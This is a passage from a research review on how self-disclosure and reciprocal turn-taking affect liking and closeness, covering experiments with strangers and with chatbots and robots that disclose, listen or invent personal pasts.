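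There are at least two ways to explain why it didn't. The first conversation may have left an impression that the second couldn't fully correct. Or the timing may matter, because a disclosure that comes right after your own feels like a response to it, while one that comes after a break feels like the next part of the exercise. The design can't separate these explanations, but either would suggest that a friend who listens all evening and opens up a week later may get less credit for it than one who opens up right away.

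Sprecher and Treger repeated the comparison in *The benefits of turn‐taking reciprocal self‐disclosure in get‐acquainted interactions*. Turn-taking again produced more attraction, but this time the advantage was clearest after the first conversation, so swapping roles afterward seems to have reduced the difference. Turn-takers also rated their partner as more responsive, enjoyed the conversation more and felt more liked by their partner. Together, these three ratings statistically explained the link between turn-taking and attraction.

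This supports the version of the interpersonal process model in which good listening can replace disclosure. But as in the diary studies, the same people supplied all the ratings, which weakens the evidence.

### Which partner likes the other more

When turn-taking pairs are compared with one-sided pairs, the average for the one-sided pairs combines disclosers and listeners. A chatbot user is always the discloser, so it matters whether disclosers or listeners are worse off.

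In a companion experiment, Sprecher and Treger randomly assigned people either to talk to a stranger or to listen to one for 12 minutes. The listeners liked their partner more, felt closer and were happier with the conversation. Treger attributed this to similarity, one of the oldest known predictors of liking. A listener has more chance to discover what the two have in common, while the talker learns almost nothing about the other person.

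So one-sidedness probably costs the discloser more than the average for one-sided pairs suggests. If T, D and L are the average liking reported by turn-takers, disclosers and listeners, and there are as many disclosers as listeners, then

T − D = [T − (D + L)/2] + (L − D)/2.

The first term on the right is the average shortfall in liking for one-sided pairs, and the second is half the gap between listeners and disclosers. As an invented example, suppose one-sided pairs like each other 0.4 points less than turn-takers on a seven-point scale, and listeners like their partner 0.3 points more than disclosers do. Disclosers would then be 0.55 points below turn-takers, and listeners 0.25 points below. The calculation combines two experiments that may not fit together exactly, but whenever listeners like their partner more than disclosers do, the disclosers' shortfall is larger than the average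 for one-sided pairs.

The woman who tells a chatbot about her lost promotion is in the less favourable role, but the experiment compares disclosing with hearing someone else disclose, not with talking about nothing personal. Collins and Miller's *Self-disclosure and liking* found that people come to like those they confide in. She might therefore like the chatbot more for having confided in it, but still like it less than she would have liked someone who confided in her.

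### Conversations by text

Most people type to chatbots, and text removes the nods and tone of voice that show a listener's interest. To measure what difference this makes, Leckfor and colleagues supplemented their face-to-face pairs with 126 pairs of students who texted each other from separate cubicles, using iPhones supplied by the researchers. Each pair had 36 minutes for either the personal or the small-talk questions, and could use emoji and react to each other's messages.

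| Average rating | In person, personal | In person, small talk | Texting, personal | Texting, small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of own disclosure (1–9) | 6.81 | 5.04 | 5.43 | 4.28 |
| Partner's responsiveness (1–5) | 4.16 | 3.86 | 3.87 | 3.61 |
| Closeness (1–7) | 3.25 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.48 |
| Wish for further contact (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.32 | 4.21 | 4.19 |

Personal questions made people feel closer by text as well as in person. The effect was smaller by text (d = 0.36) than in person (d = 0.50), but not significantly. Texting lowered closeness overall, enough that strangers who texted about their most treasured memories ended up about as close as strangers who made small talk in person.

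The personal questions did not significantly increase the students' wish for further contact. Leckfor and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected never to see each other again. People can expect to talk to a chatbot again, so a pleasant first conversation might be more likely to lead to a second.

An exploratory analysis linked the lower closeness after texting to lower self-disclosure. Texters disclosed less, and people who disclosed less found their partner less responsive and felt less close. Of the total standardized effect of 0.31, disclosure alone accounted for 0.17, and the path through disclosure and then responsiveness accounted for another 0.10. Texting didn't make partners seem less responsive except through lower disclosure. Although these results tie closeness to what people said about themselves, they aren't clear support for one-sided closeness, because those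 who said more had probably also heard more. Both partners in every pair answered the same questions, and people whose partners disclosed deeply tended to do so themselves.

Typing speed may explain part of the result. Typing something on a phone can take up to three times as long as saying it, so people can say less in 36 minutes of texting. Chatbot users also have to type, but the chatbot replies in seconds and they can continue past 36 minutes.

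*From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013) found that communicating by text can make people more open. In the experiment, 85 students each worked with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, and the analysis included 79 of them. Each pair came up with ten survival tips for new students, either in person or over AOL Instant Messenger. They took turns giving five tips each, with reasons, and the partner went first. The partner's tips were always the same, but in one version the reasons for two of them included intimate disclosures.

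Students who read these disclosures on a screen found them more intimate than students who heard them in person did, and disclosed more intimate things in return. Jiang and colleagues explain this with an idea from research on online communication, that people who have little information about someone infer a lot from it. Someone who can't see a face or hear a voice may give a single personal remark more weight than they would in person.

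The disagreement with Leckfor and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Jiang's task ended after ten tips, however long they took to type, while Leckfor's ended when time ran out. Jiang also fixed what the partner revealed, so a more forthcoming partner couldn't explain the students' greater openness. Leckfor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies that found more disclosure in person than online (r = .21), but almost no difference in the experiments alone (r = .04). Overall, text doesn't seem to stop people from opening up if they have enough time.

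In Jiang's experiment, text made disclosures more intimate, but a chatbot that says nothing about itself gives the user no disclosure to amplify. Text might amplify the chatbot's sympathy instead, though the experiment didn't test that. If the chatbot invented a memory, that would be the kind of remark that text makes more intimate.

Jiang and colleagues also describe an explanation for reciprocity other than the need to restore balance. When people are unsure how to behave with a stranger, they copy what the stranger does. On this account, a partner's disclosure mainly shows that personal talk is acceptable. A chatbot could show this without disclosing anything, for example by telling the user that many people find it easier to start with how they felt than with what happened.

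Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting strangers*, moved the turn-taking comparison online. Strangers had two conversations and either took turns disclosing or reciprocated only in the second. The study added a third condition, relevant to chatbots, with no reciprocity at all. Turn-taking produced more liking than either alternative in both conversations, and more trust than delayed reciprocity.

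One-sided disclosure reduced liking, but the strangers' trust and liking still rose from the first conversation to the second in every condition, including the one without reciprocity. This is evidence against the idea that an unreturned confidence immediately puts people off. Social penetration theory predicts that a one-sided relationship will eventually stall, and two conversations are too few to rule that out.

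### Asking questions

In the experiments so far, the one-sided partner has mostly just listened. A chatbot can also ask about what the user has said. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) used text conversations to test whether asking questions makes people more likeable.

In the first experiment, 199 pairs of strangers chatted online for 15 minutes. The researchers secretly told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. On a seven-point scale, frequent askers were liked more by their partners (5.79) than infrequent askers were (5.31), an effect size (d) of 0.35. In a second experiment with 169 pairs, both people were told how many questions to ask, and d was 0.27. The number of questions people asked did not affect how much they liked their partner.

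These effects are about as large as the average effect of hearing an intimate disclosure in Collins and Miller's experiments. But the question-asking experiments don't show that a partner can replace disclosures with questions without any loss, because the askers were free to talk about themselves. Even those who asked often included a question in only 39% of their messages, which left plenty of room for disclosure. The experiments therefore compared more and less inquisitive people, who probably all revealed something. Huang and colleagues suspect that questions would backfire if the asker never disclosed anything, and propose testing what happens when someone asks fifty questions.

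The kind of question also matters. Coders sorted the questions in both experiments into types, and only follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other person has just said, predicted liking. Chatbots can easily ask these. If the woman says she is ashamed to tell her husband about the promotion, a chatbot can ask "What do you think he would say?" rather than change the subject with "Do you have any hobbies?"

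Another 612 people read transcripts from the second experiment. They did not like people who asked many questions any better, but they preferred people who had been asked many, perhaps because those people had revealed more and seemed more interesting. People therefore seem to like someone more for asking questions only when they are the one answering, but they can like someone more for disclosing even when they are just onlookers.

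### Two explanations from the same data

Huang and colleagues explain the effect by responsiveness. Independent raters judged the frequent askers to be more responsive, and this difference accounted for part of the extra liking. In an earlier draft of the paper, Huang and colleagues proposed instead that people enjoy talking about themselves and credit the person who got them to do it. People whose partner asked many questions wrote more, and their word count also accounted for part of the extra liking. In the second experiment, word count accounted for about 40% of the extra liking and responsiveness for roughly a quarter, but the confidence intervals are too wide to clearly favor either explanation, and both may be true.

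Which explanation is right matters more for a chatbot than for a person. If people like an asker because they enjoy talking about themselves, the user's beliefs about what the chatbot is should matter little. If they like an asker because the questions show interest, the user has to believe the chatbot is interested in her, and she may doubt that of a machine.

The draft also proposes an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Researchers would tell people that their partner's questions were chosen at random, which would remove any sign of interest but keep the opportunity to talk. If people still liked the asker more, the pleasure of disclosing would be the better explanation. A user who thinks of a chatbot's questions as automatic output is in a somewhat similar position, though the chatbot's questions do respond to what she said.

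### How far to trust the question studies

Francesca Gino, one of the question paper's five authors, has been accused of data fraud in other work. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data for their joint papers, the other four authors all state that she had no part in collecting these data. An independent audit later found several minor reporting errors but confirmed the paper's conclusions, according to *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*. The accusations are therefore not a good reason to reject these experiments.

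There is better reason to doubt the paper's third study, which used recordings of speed dates. Among 110 daters, those who asked more follow-up questions got more offers of a second date. Daters whose follow-up rate was eight percentage points higher got about one more offer in 20 dates. But once the researchers controlled for how desirable each person was across all their dates, the link became much weaker and was no longer significant. People who ask good questions may be more attractive in other ways. Kluger and Malloy reanalysed the speed dates in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* and reached different conclusions, and the original team replied that the reanalysis contained mistakes. This dispute doesn't affect the two chat experiments, because the researchers decided at random who would ask more questions in those.

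### The Carnegie effect

Well before these studies, psychologists had tested the advice that people will like you if you get them to talk about themselves. They named the result the Carnegie effect, after the self-help author who made the advice famous, Dale Carnegie. In *Disclosure and attraction* (Wiggins, 1986), 84 women each talked for 14 minutes with a partner who was secretly part of the experiment. The partner got some of the women to talk about themselves a lot and others only a little, on topics of low, moderate or high intimacy.

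The women who talked more about themselves liked their partner more and were keener to meet her again. They did not find her more interesting, perhaps because they had learned little about her. The intimacy of the topic made no overall difference. Of the several explanations Wiggins tested, the best fit was inferred liking, apparently the impression that the partner liked them. Sprecher and Treger's turn-takers also felt that their partner liked them more, so these two different kinds of conversation may increase liking partly in the same way.

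In Wiggins's study of the Carnegie effect, women who talked more liked their partner more than women who talked less did. This is hard to reconcile with Sprecher and Treger's companion experiment, in which the talkers liked their partner less than the listeners did. The two studies make slightly different comparisons, and Wiggins's is small, with only about 42 women at each level of talking. But I suspect the results differ mostly because of the listeners. Wiggins's listener had the job of drawing the other woman out, whereas Sprecher and Treger's listeners were ordinary participants who happened to get that role.

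If so, a chatbot is more like Wiggins's listener. It can keep a conversation on the user, follow up on every detail and never look bored. Experiments with average strangers may not show how much closeness a good listener can create, and comparing a chatbot with ordinary students might make it look better than comparing it with a skilled listener would.

### What one-sidedness costs

Strangers usually like each other less and feel less close when only one of them discloses than when they take turns, though some liking still develops. The difference is probably mainly in how the person disclosing feels. A partner who asks good questions can probably make up for some of this, but none of these experiments compared an excellent listener who reveals nothing with an equally good one who also confides.

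How much people like a reply may also depend on how closely it fits what came before it. *The Evaluational Consequences of Topic Reciprocity and Self-Disclosure Reciprocity* (1987) reports an experiment on how people judge replies to a disclosure. The prediction was that people would like a reply best if it matched both the topic and the intimacy of the disclosure, less if it matched only one, and least if it matched neither. The results supported this order on at least some measures. A chatbot that stays with the lost promotion but offers no story of its own would come in the middle, above a friend who answers with a remark about the weather.

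How much one-sided disclosure reduces liking for a chatbot depends on why it reduces liking between people. One reason is that disclosers learn nothing about their partner, so they can't find shared interests or experiences. A chatbot that says nothing about itself has this problem as badly as any silent stranger, and it can't fix it by revealing more later. Another reason seems to be that disclosers don't feel liked. A chatbot can do a good deal about this by responding warmly to everything a user writes, although the user may discount warmth that every user gets.

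The third possible reason is suspicion. If the woman told a friend about the promotion and the friend only answered with more questions, she might begin to wonder whether the friend disapproved of her or didn't trust her. A person always has something to disclose, so saying nothing looks like a choice. A chatbot has no private life to keep from her, and if she understands this, she has no reason to feel snubbed by its silence about itself.

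A person who reveals nothing may be hiding something, whereas a chatbot has nothing to tell, but this difference probably explains only part of why one-sided disclosure reduces liking. In Sprecher's experiments, the researchers decided who would disclose and who would listen, so the disclosers had no reason to suspect that their partners were hiding anything. One-sided pairs still liked each other less than mutual pairs did. People may therefore also like a chatbot less when it reveals nothing, even though it has nothing to tell.

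## Experiments that vary what the chatbot says about itself

Experiments with chatbots should isolate the effect of a partner's disclosure better than experiments with strangers, because even a stranger who says little has a life that the other person can wonder about. A chatbot has only the disclosures its designers give it, and researchers can remove these, make them more intimate or replace them with facts about software without changing the user's task. Few experiments have made full use of this advantage.

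In several experiments, a chatbot's disclosures changed either how much users revealed or how close they felt, but not both.

### From hardware facts to a counsellor's life

Long before today's chatbots, Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied how to get consumers to reveal intimate information to a computer. The computer had no human persona. It disclosed technical facts about itself, such as its speed, before asking a personal question. Moon found that people's willingness to reveal intimate information depended on whether the computer gave information about itself first (reciprocity) and on the sequence of the questions. In a second experiment, exchanging intimate information affected how people behaved in later interactions.

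A computer that states a true fact about its processor risks nothing, so it is hard to see the remark as a confidence that the user has to reciprocate. Moon's result fits better with the view that people apply social rules to machines with little thought. The computer's remark may also have cued people to talk about themselves. But Moon studied what people would reveal, and someone can answer a machine's questions fully without feeling any closer to it.

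Two decades later, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tried a much more personal kind of disclosure in *I Hear You, I Feel You* (2020). Lee's 2021 dissertation, *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, reports the study at length. For three weeks, 47 students in Japan chatted with a bot for seven to ten minutes a day and used it to keep a journal of their moods and experiences. Every other day, the bot also asked them two sensitive questions, such as how they would prefer to die. It revealed nothing about itself to any of them during the journal or the sensitive questions.

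Between the journal and the questions, one group of 16 students had no conversation. The other two groups had small talk with the bot, which spoke about itself in general terms to one group (15 students) and described deeper thoughts and feelings to the other (16 students).

The bot spoke in the first person, but Lee told the students that its material came from a human counsellor's background and experience, so its disclosures were neither clearly true nor clearly invented. Lee got the idea from Timothy Bickmore and colleagues, whose virtual counsellors told human life stories either as their own or as someone else's. Users seemed more engaged by the first-person stories and didn't report feeling that they were dishonest.

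The bot's small talk most clearly affected the answers to the sensitive questions. The high-disclosure group wrote the longest answers, followed by the low-disclosure group. Both groups revealed more of their feelings than the group without small talk, and the gap widened after about day 11. The groups did not differ in how much factual information they revealed. In the journal, the students who had small talk with the bot wrote more than the others, but not more intimately.

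Lee also asked the students how intimate they felt with the bot, on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Intimacy after week 1 | Intimacy after week 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No small talk, no disclosure | 4.43 | 4.75 | +0.32 |
| Small talk, low disclosure | 4.38 | 5.13 | +0.75 |
| Small talk, high disclosure | 4.93 | 5.87 | +0.94 |

By the end, the high-disclosure group felt significantly closer to the bot than the no-disclosure group did. The bot's disclosures may not explain the whole difference, because the no-disclosure group also missed out on small talk. The bot mostly asked these students questions, and one of them compared it to filling in a survey every day. They might have felt closer to a bot that said nothing about itself but chatted about films.

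The low- and high-disclosure groups make a fairer comparison, because they had small talk on the same topics on the same days. Intimacy grew by 0.19 points more in the high-disclosure group than in the low-disclosure group, where it grew by 0.43 points more than in the group without small talk. Neither figure is precise, because each group had only about 16 students, but they suggest that friendly conversation mattered at least as much as how deeply the bot disclosed.

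In interviews, some students in the high-disclosure group described something like an obligation between them and the bot. One felt responsible for answering seriously because the bot had shared its own experience and thoughts. Another expected advice in return for opening up, got none and concluded that the bot didn't care. So a chatbot's disclosure can also raise people's expectations, which leaves them disappointed if it then responds poorly to what they share.

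### Playing Fast Friends with a language model

Lee's bot mostly followed a script. A large language model can make up an answer to almost any personal question, so it can take one side of the Fast Friends procedure. In *Can LLMs and humans be friends?*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave young Korean adults 33 of the original 36 questions, in three 15-minute sets of 11. Their partner was OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing a person with a birth year, a gender and a personality. It had to answer every question too, which included inventing a most treasured memory.

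After each set, users rated how close they felt to the partner compared with their other relationships and with other people's close relationships. They also rated how much they liked the partner and how much they would like to work with them on a project. In the first study, 29 users believed they were talking to a person in another room, and their average closeness rose from 2.27 to 2.68 and then 3.52 out of seven. In the second study, with 53 users, closeness again rose significantly from set to set. Liking and willingness to work together rose somewhat in the first study but not significantly in the second.

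Hong and colleagues conclude that gradual self-disclosure increases intimacy regardless of "persona reciprocity". This sounds as if it makes no difference whether the chatbot discloses anything in return, but they were testing something else. By reciprocity they mean similarity between the user and the chatbot's persona. Users first rated 15 statements about their personality, values and interests, such as "I adapt easily to new situations", from 1 to 7. The persona then received either the same ratings, a neutral 4 for everything, or the opposite ratings:

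opposite rating = 8 − user's rating.

A user who chose 6 for adapting easily would get a partner with a 2. Someone who chose 4 for everything would get the same personality in all three groups, so the manipulation was weak for people with moderate views of themselves. More importantly, the chatbot answered the personal questions in every group, so the experiments can't show what happens when it says nothing about itself.

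They can't isolate the effect of gradually deeper questions either. As the questions became more personal, users also spent more time with their partner, and no comparison group made small talk for the same 45 minutes. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot asked users for facts in one session and feelings in the other. Users felt closer to it in the second session regardless of the order, so closeness grew even when the questions became less emotional. Some of the increase that Hong and colleagues found may therefore reflect time spent together.

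Similarity had an inconsistent effect. In the first study, users whose partner was their opposite felt closer than those whose partner matched them (p = .04), though there were only about ten people per group. In the second, the difference was not significant (p = .49). It would be a mistake to conclude from this that similarity is irrelevant, and a similar result for real reciprocity would prove just as little. If the second study had about 18 users per group, the standard error of d between two groups would be roughly

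√(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.33.

A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.65 in each direction. In the human experiments that Collins and Miller pooled, hearing an intimate disclosure increased liking by about d = 0.27. A study of this size would detect an effect that small only about one time in eight.

The group averages point the same way. Hong and colleagues print one set of averages for both studies, apparently by mistake, and it matches the overall scores of only the second. If the averages are from the second study, users paired with an opposite persona ended at 4.36 and users paired with a matching persona at 3.62. A difference of three quarters of a point would be important if real, but the study was too small to tell whether it was.

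A close match between the chatbot's persona and the user may even have done harm by making the chatbot's answers seem copied. One user in the first study felt that the chatbot already knew their personal details and was repeating them back. Another user, whose chatbot also had a matching persona, said, "I felt like I was the only one speaking sincerely." In the second study, the model revised its drafts to sound more casual and expressed sympathy only for concerns that its persona shared. Initial closeness ratings were higher than in the first study, but some users found the sympathy excessive.

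Hong and colleagues advise designers to include disclosures by the chatbot "even when the content is fabricated". Their experiments provide no evidence that this helps, because every version of their chatbot made such disclosures.

### An invented past that matches the user's problem

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the imagined replies to the woman who lost a promotion. The researchers recruited 210 people in the United States to discuss a real worry about work or their career with one of three chatbots, assigned at random. The analysis covers the 170 who passed an attention check and stayed on topic.

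All three chatbots used GPT-4o. One gave advice and said nothing about itself. Another added brief, general remarks about its feelings or preferences, such as admiring cardiology when the user was thinking about medical school. The third had an invented past in which it had faced and solved the user's problem. In one conversation, it said it had realized its work was going unnoticed, made itself more visible to senior managers and won a promotion.

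| Average score | No disclosure | General remarks | Matched invented past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt a bond with the chatbot (1–7) | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Found the chatbot relevant to them (1–7) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Depth of user's disclosures (0–3) | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Depth of chatbot's disclosures (0–3) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Empathy in chatbot's messages (0–3) | 0.93 | 1.49 | 0.69 |

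Users gave the first two scores, and GPT-4o rated the messages for the other three. Compared with no disclosure, the matched past strengthened the feeling of a bond by about d = 0.7, and general remarks strengthened it by about d = 0.2. The smaller effect is close to the average in experiments with people, but with fewer than 60 users per group, it could easily be zero.

The amount of disclosure can't explain why the chatbot with the matched past did so much better, because it disclosed less deeply on average than the one that made general remarks. It also expressed the least empathy of the three, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a partner's disclosure creates closeness only by making the partner seem warm. But a story about the same problem can convey understanding without sympathetic phrases, and Oh and colleagues didn't ask users how understood they felt.

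The result is also hard to explain by mutual vulnerability. The study information described the partner as a chatbot, and users picked its past from five profiles before they started, so they had good reason to know that nobody had lived through the story. Parasocial attachment explains the result more easily because it doesn't require a real person.

But the design doesn't show that the invented life itself created the bond. Only users in the matched group could choose their chatbot, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased those users' sense of connection. The chatbot's invented past also included a solution to the user's problem, so the advice may have been more relevant. A better control would let users choose between advisers and give them the same advice in the third person, without an invented career, for example by saying that some people in this position have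 made their work more visible to senior managers.

Giving the chatbot a matched past brought users closer to it but didn't lead them to disclose more overall. Within those conversations, users tended to disclose deeply after the chatbot did. Their next messages were deeply personal 62% of the time after a deep disclosure from the chatbot, and 25% of the time after its other messages. With the chatbot that made general remarks, the figures were 43% and 45%.

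The gap of 37 percentage points is turn-by-turn evidence, which research on reciprocity has often lacked. But Oh and colleagues did not randomize when the chatbot told its stories. It may have told them when the conversation was already personal and the user would have disclosed next anyway. Users of the silent chatbot wrote deeply personal messages 38% of the time, compared with 25% after the matched chatbot's other messages. The stories may therefore have changed when people opened up, with little effect on how often they did.

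A project on student stress found a clearer benefit for disclosure. Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, compared two chatbots that asked students the same questions about academic stress. One first shared worries of its own, which must have been invented. Stress scores from conversations with the disclosing chatbot were within one point of those from a standard questionnaire 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the other chatbot. Students also described the causes of their stress more concretely. *Enhancing academic stress assessment through self-disclosure chatbots* (2025) reports that they also reflected more deeply and came up with more practical plans.

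These students may have said more because the worries the chatbot described gave them an example of a useful answer. A sample answer on a form can have the same effect without creating any closeness. The findings are good evidence that a chatbot's self-disclosure can improve what users tell it, but they don't show whether users felt closer to it.

### Characters who mention their friends

The experiments so far used volunteers who knew they were in a study. Jeong and Jung (2025), in *AI with Friends?*, instead ran a randomized experiment on a commercial South Korean platform where people chat with AI characters. Several thousand users received messages in which a character mentioned "my acquaintance", "my friend" or "my close friend". This invented disclosure is shallow, revealing little more than that the character knows people.

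In the preliminary results, these mentions increased engagement, mainly because users who replied went on to interact more. Mentioning a closer tie did not consistently work better than mentioning a moderate one, and the effect did not depend systematically on how deep the user's relationship with the character already was. Social penetration theory predicts that more intimate disclosures should suit more developed relationships, but the disclosures here may have been too slight to test that.

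Engagement is a poor measure of closeness. If a character mentions a friend, the user may ask about the friend out of curiosity. The finding about users who replied also needs careful interpretation, because random assignment makes the groups comparable when they receive the message, but different messages may attract different people to reply. If mentioning a friend put off casual users, those who remained would be more talkative on average, even if the message made no one talk more.

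The experiment's strength is that it studied people who had chosen to talk to these characters. For them, a character's friend is part of its story, as it would be in a novel. Jeong and Jung suggest that plausibility limits what such disclosures can achieve, and a friend is more plausible for a fictional character than for a bank's help-desk chatbot.

### A robot that talked about other people

In a robot experiment, disclosure had the opposite effect to the one researchers expected. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort plastic pipe fittings next to an industrial robot arm, which also sorted pipes and made small talk through a speech system that used GPT-4o. The robot shared as little as possible about itself with half of the participants and mentioned invented past conversations with other people to the rest. About 17% of the low-disclosure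 robot's remarks revealed something about itself, compared with 46% of the high-disclosure robot's.

People revealed less to the robot that disclosed more. They also thought they had disclosed less and rated their teamwork and coordination with it lower. The difference was mainly in what people volunteered. When the robot prompted them directly, the two groups disclosed about equally.

Ratings of felt connection, the experiment's nearest measure of closeness, did not differ between the groups on average. People with more experience of working with robots tended to feel less connected to the high-disclosure robot, but the statistical model behind that finding was not significant overall. The experiment is evidence that disclosure by a machine can make people less forthcoming, but much weaker evidence that it makes them feel more distant.

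Pineda and colleagues offer three explanations: personal talk didn't suit an industrial arm, people didn't take its disclosures as genuine, and they worried about privacy. Some interviews support the second. One participant in the high-disclosure group felt that the robot was trying to trick people into talking, and wanted it to share something first. The robot had been sharing invented experiences throughout, but this participant evidently didn't count them. Another remembered hearing how many directions the arm could move in, but little else about the robot itself.

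However, the most explicit complaint about authenticity came from a participant in the low-disclosure group, who ignored the robot's questions about hobbies and favourite colours, knowing that it had neither, and called the exchange "very disingenuous". This complaint therefore can't explain why people told the high-disclosure robot less.

Concern about privacy seems to me at least as good an explanation. The participant who suspected a trick also feared that the robot would repeat the conversation to the next worker, and said nothing more. The fear was reasonable, because the robot kept bringing up what other people had supposedly told it. If the woman who lost the promotion confided in a colleague, who replied with a story about someone else's demotion, she would learn little about the colleague except that they might repeat her story too. The experiment may therefore show the harm of seeming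 indiscreet more than that of self-disclosure.

### Whether a disclosure has to seem genuine

An "authentic" disclosure could mean one that is true, one the user believes, or one that merely suits the speaker. The experimental results differ for each meaning.

A chatbot's self-disclosure doesn't seem to need to be true to bring users closer. Moon's computer drew people out with true facts about its hardware, but Oh and colleagues' chatbot created a stronger bond by describing a past it had never had. Users may not need to believe the disclosure either, since those users knew they were talking to a chatbot. In Hong and colleagues' second study, telling users that their partner was an AI made no significant difference to closeness, even though the partner still claimed human memories.

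The evidence better supports the idea that a disclosure has to suit the speaker and the moment. An invented career setback worked when the user had asked for career help. Invented conversations did badly when they came from a robot arm, and a persona that matched the user too closely could seem to echo the user. This idea would also explain why an obviously fictional character can mention a friend without seeming dishonest. But this pattern comes from experiments that differ in many other ways, and none of them told some users that a story was real and others that it was made up.

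People may also want different things from a machine. In the *Ephemerality-Framing* experiment, some users said they would open up more if they thought the chatbot had real feelings. Others preferred a partner that was clearly not human, because obviously simulated emotions made them less worried about being judged. The average effect of authenticity across the two groups could be close to zero even if it mattered to nearly everyone. Users who thought chatbots were more intelligent felt closer to this one but wrote shorter replies, another sign that closeness and disclosure don't always go together.

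A direct test would give three groups of users the same story about a lost promotion. One group would be told that the chatbot had made it up, another that it came from a real person, and the third would hear it in the third person. A fourth group would get equally warm and useful replies with no story. If the invented first-person story still produced the most closeness, it would be hard to argue that people need to believe a disclosure for it to make them feel closer.

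The largest gap is that none of the experiments since Moon's compared a chatbot that talks truthfully about being software with one that says nothing about itself. In the robot experiment, the participant who heard a technical fact about the arm still felt that it had shared little, but this is only a hint. Technical facts may prompt people to answer without making them feel that they know the speaker.

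Only two experiments, Lee's and Oh and colleagues', compared disclosure with no disclosure and also measured closeness. In Lee's experiment, users of the disclosing bots revealed more and felt closer, but they had also had small talk. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the matched past created a stronger bond without increasing what users revealed, so a chatbot's disclosures can apparently affect closeness without first getting people to confide more.

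| Study | What the machine disclosed | Comparison | Sample | Effect on user disclosure | Effect on closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | True technical facts about the computer | No such facts | Consumers, two experiments | More willing to reveal intimate information | Not the focus |
| Lee | A counsellor's experiences, told in the first person | No disclosure and no small talk; also low against high disclosure | 47 students, three weeks | Longer answers and more feelings on sensitive questions | Higher by week 3 with high disclosure than with none, but small talk also differed |
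| Hong and colleagues | Invented answers to personal questions | Matching, neutral or opposite persona; none silent about itself | 29 and 53 young adults | Not compared between groups | Rose over the session; effect of similarity inconsistent |
| Oh and colleagues | General remarks, or an invented past matched to the user's worry | No disclosure | 170 adults | No overall increase with the matched past | Clearly stronger bond with the matched past; small, uncertain gain from general remarks |
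| Park and colleagues | The chatbot's own worries | Same questions, no disclosure | Students | More concrete answers | Not reported |
| Jeong and Jung | Invented friends and acquaintances | Messages with different ties, apparently including none | Several thousand platform users | Not measured; engagement increased | Not measured |
| Pineda and colleagues | Invented past conversations | Low disclosure | 50 adults | Less disclosure to the high-disclosure robot | No average difference in felt connection |

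## Experiments with chatbots that listen and respond

A chatbot's story about its own career may make users feel closer to it because it makes them feel understood. If so, the interpersonal process model implies that a chatbot could get the same result without a story, by responding well. A test of this would keep the chatbot silent about itself and vary only how it responds. In the experiments most similar to this test, a warm chatbot made people feel closer to it, but a robot that listened attentively got people to talk more without making them feel closer.

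### Warm, default and factual chatbots

In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) varied a chatbot's manner in two experiments. In Study 1, 163 people in Italy chatted with it by text for eight minutes about anything they liked. One version was warm, empathetic and human-like, another kept to facts and tasks and avoided emotional language, and a third ran on the model's default settings. People felt closer to the warm chatbot than to either of the others, and found it more human-like and empathetic.

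Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that the default chatbot scored about the same as the factual one. This makes it less likely that the warm chatbot did well only because the factual one was unusually cold. But default settings differ between models, and Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have become more relational over time, so a newer default might score closer to the warm version.

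Neither the paper's abstract nor Dolan's report gives effect sizes, but the sample size implies a rough lower limit. With about 54 people in each group, an ordinary comparison reaches significance only when d is about 0.38 or more, so the measured effect on closeness was probably at least that large. Personal questions had an effect of about that minimum size between students who texted each other. The true effect of warmth could be smaller, because significant results from samples of this size tend to overestimate effects.

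In Study 2, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from the Fast Friends procedure, in either the warm or the factual style. The warm style again made people feel closer. The personal questions led people to disclose more but increased closeness only indirectly.

That is a weaker result than personal questions produce between people. One possible reason is that both partners answer in the original Fast Friends procedure, so when the questions get more personal, each person also hears more personal answers. In Dolan's description of Study 2, the user answered questions from the chatbot.

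### Whether the warm chatbot talked about itself

A relational style can include more than listening. A language model told to be human-like may write "I'd have been crushed too" to the woman who lost her promotion, unless its designers also tell it not to. Neither the abstract nor Dolan's report mentions a rule against such remarks. Some of the extra closeness may therefore have come from invented disclosure, so the experiments can't be treated as a test of listening alone.

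Even a warm reply with no anecdote often makes small claims about the speaker. "I'm so sorry, I really feel for you" attributes a feeling to the chatbot, while "Losing a promotion hurts, and hiding it must be tiring" offers much the same support without doing so. Researchers could find out how much this matters by scoring the chatbot's messages for statements about itself, as Oh and colleagues did in their experiment with invented careers. If the warm chatbot said almost nothing about itself, Telari's results would be much stronger evidence for the responsiveness explanation.

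### From deeper questions to closeness

Telari and colleagues explain the indirect effect of deeper questions as a chain. Deeper questions lead users to disclose more, users who disclose more find the chatbot more responsive, and users who find it more responsive feel closer to it. This makes sense, because a chatbot has more opportunity to be supportive when a user says she is hiding something from her husband than when she only describes her commute.

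Mediation analysis estimates a chain like this with one equation per link. In simplified form:

disclosure = a × depth of questions + error

perceived responsiveness = b × disclosure + error

closeness = c × perceived responsiveness + error

indirect effect = a × b × c

The full equations also allow more direct routes, such as from depth straight to closeness. As a hypothetical example, suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and c is 0.6, all in standard deviations. Their product is 0.12, so a chain can have a small effect even when its links are fairly strong.

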